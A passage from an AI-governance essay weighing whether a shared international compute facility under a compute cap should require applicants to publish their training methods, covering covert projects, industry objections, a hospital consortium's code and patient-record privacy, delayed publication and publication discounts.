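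Publishing methods would also help anyone training AI in secret. The project accepts this drawback because it thinks hidden projects would have too few chips to catch up. In the version of the scenario where China cheats, the secret project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. At the start of 2029 the world has about 200 million, half of them used for AI research, so the open projects have about 200 times as much computing power. Still, *Additional research for Plan A* reports that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

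A compute cap strict enough to make a shared facility necessary would weaken this defence. If the cap left only one million chips for legal research, the same hidden project would have half as many chips as everyone else combined. The AI Futures Project similarly told a reader who wanted to dismantle the chip industry that 100,000 hidden chips would bring little advantage under Plan A but might bring one if legal AI research had stopped.

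Another reader feared that researchers would discover and publish a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. That reader wanted to restrict knowledge of advanced methods to people with security clearance, as governments have done with nuclear weapons. The project answered that such limits on speech would probably make it harder for the public to judge AI's risks, though it was open to stricter rules if governments had the will. Other commenters warned that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerous, and that nobody can take back a published method. A facility that starts with secrecy can still publish later, so it has good reason to be cautious about publishing the first few methods of a new kind.

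### Would companies and states accept it?

Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that "compulsory disclosure will damage incentives" to find new methods. The project replies that this is "a feature, not a bug", because it wants progress in methods to slow down.

Openness might not slow progress much. A company that discovers a method can still be the first to use it, and letting researchers publish, which they like to do, may help it attract better people. According to a comment on the launch post, Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the plan, found that argument compelling and agreed that regulation would have to do most of the slowing. Companies might also turn to research that rivals can't use without the same private data or hardware. The project admits that companies might avoid safety tests if they couldn't hide embarrassing results. A shared facility that published everything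 would therefore have to require such tests.

Political acceptance is probably the largest obstacle. The METR evaluator supports full openness but writes that it would wipe out extremely valuable company secrets and give away much of the American lead over China, and expects a more limited system based on outside auditors. The project's team predicts opposition from leading companies and much of the US executive branch. One member told a sceptical reader that the plan could work with less openness. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the team gives something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening.

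Such opposition could defeat the purpose of offering access to a shared facility, which is to persuade states to accept the cap. A state whose companies depend on secret methods may stay out if access requires publishing them.

### The hospitals' code and the patients' records

The hospital consortium has little to lose by publishing its training code, because the code uses standard methods. Other hospitals could reuse it, and outsiders might find mistakes that two reviewers missed.

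The facility would save time too. Reviewing the hospitals' job takes an estimated 80 hours, 50 of them spent reading code. If 50 hospital groups each wrote their own program, the reviews would take 4,000 hours. If the first group published its program and the other 49 used it unchanged, the total would fall to

80 + (49 × 30) = 1,550 hours.

The patient records, however, should stay sealed. Publishing identifiable records without consent is unlawful in many countries and would not help outsiders understand the training method. The new weights should also stay sealed, since they may contain fragments of the records. The consortium could publish the number of notes, the dates they cover and the fingerprint of the whole set.

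Someone also has to check the code before publication. Programmers often copy a few real records into a test file, and error logs can contain the text that caused the error. Software could search for names and dates, but a person at one of the hospitals should read whatever it flags. The code may also reveal how the hospitals' computers connect to one another, which would be useful to an attacker.

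A developer with a valuable method could lose more by publishing it than the whole job costs. A biology group may have reason to keep its code secret because the code could help someone design a pathogen. The facility should be able to refuse publication of such code even if the applicant is willing.

### Publishing later, or for a lower price

A facility could let applicants keep their methods secret for a fixed time. Patent offices do something similar, usually publishing an application 18 months after the inventor files it. The applicant would leave an encrypted copy of its code and a fingerprint with the facility, then release the key on the agreed date. If the facility doubted the applicant would release the key, several states could each hold a share of it.

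How much publication reduces the incentive to race depends on how long it is delayed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead over China in AI models at perhaps eight months. With an 18-month delay, a leading developer could use a secret method for longer than its lead, and would have nearly as much reason to race as before. A three-month delay would reduce that incentive more, but fewer developers would accept it.

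Delayed publication comes too late to help with the decision on a job, but it lets outsiders judge past decisions, especially if the facility publishes the reviewers' reasons along with the code. Reviewers who expect this will probably take more care. The facility could extend the delay for a method that turns out to be dangerous. It would need independent experts to approve each extension, because developers would have an incentive to claim that their profitable methods were dangerous.

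A facility could also charge half price to applicants who agree to publish their code within, say, a year. EuroHPC already attaches a condition to computing time by requiring applicants to let it publish their final reports. The hospitals would save about $3,850 on a $7,700 job and give up almost nothing. Applicants with the most valuable secrets would still pay full price to keep them. A developer using 10,000 chips for 100 days at $2.50 per chip-hour could save $30 million by publishing, but would pay the full $60 million if its method were worth $1 billion.

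This works only if the full price is fair. Under a strict cap, applicants may have nowhere else to go, so a facility that charged ten times as much for confidentiality would in effect force poorer applicants to publish. The facility could instead base the full price on what the job costs to run, including the slower running and extra checks that confidentiality requires, and let member states pay for the discount.

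The staff and the host state can also infer from who pays for secrecy which applicants have something worth stealing. The facility shouldn't publish a list of these applicants, and it would help if some applicants with nothing to hide chose secrecy too.
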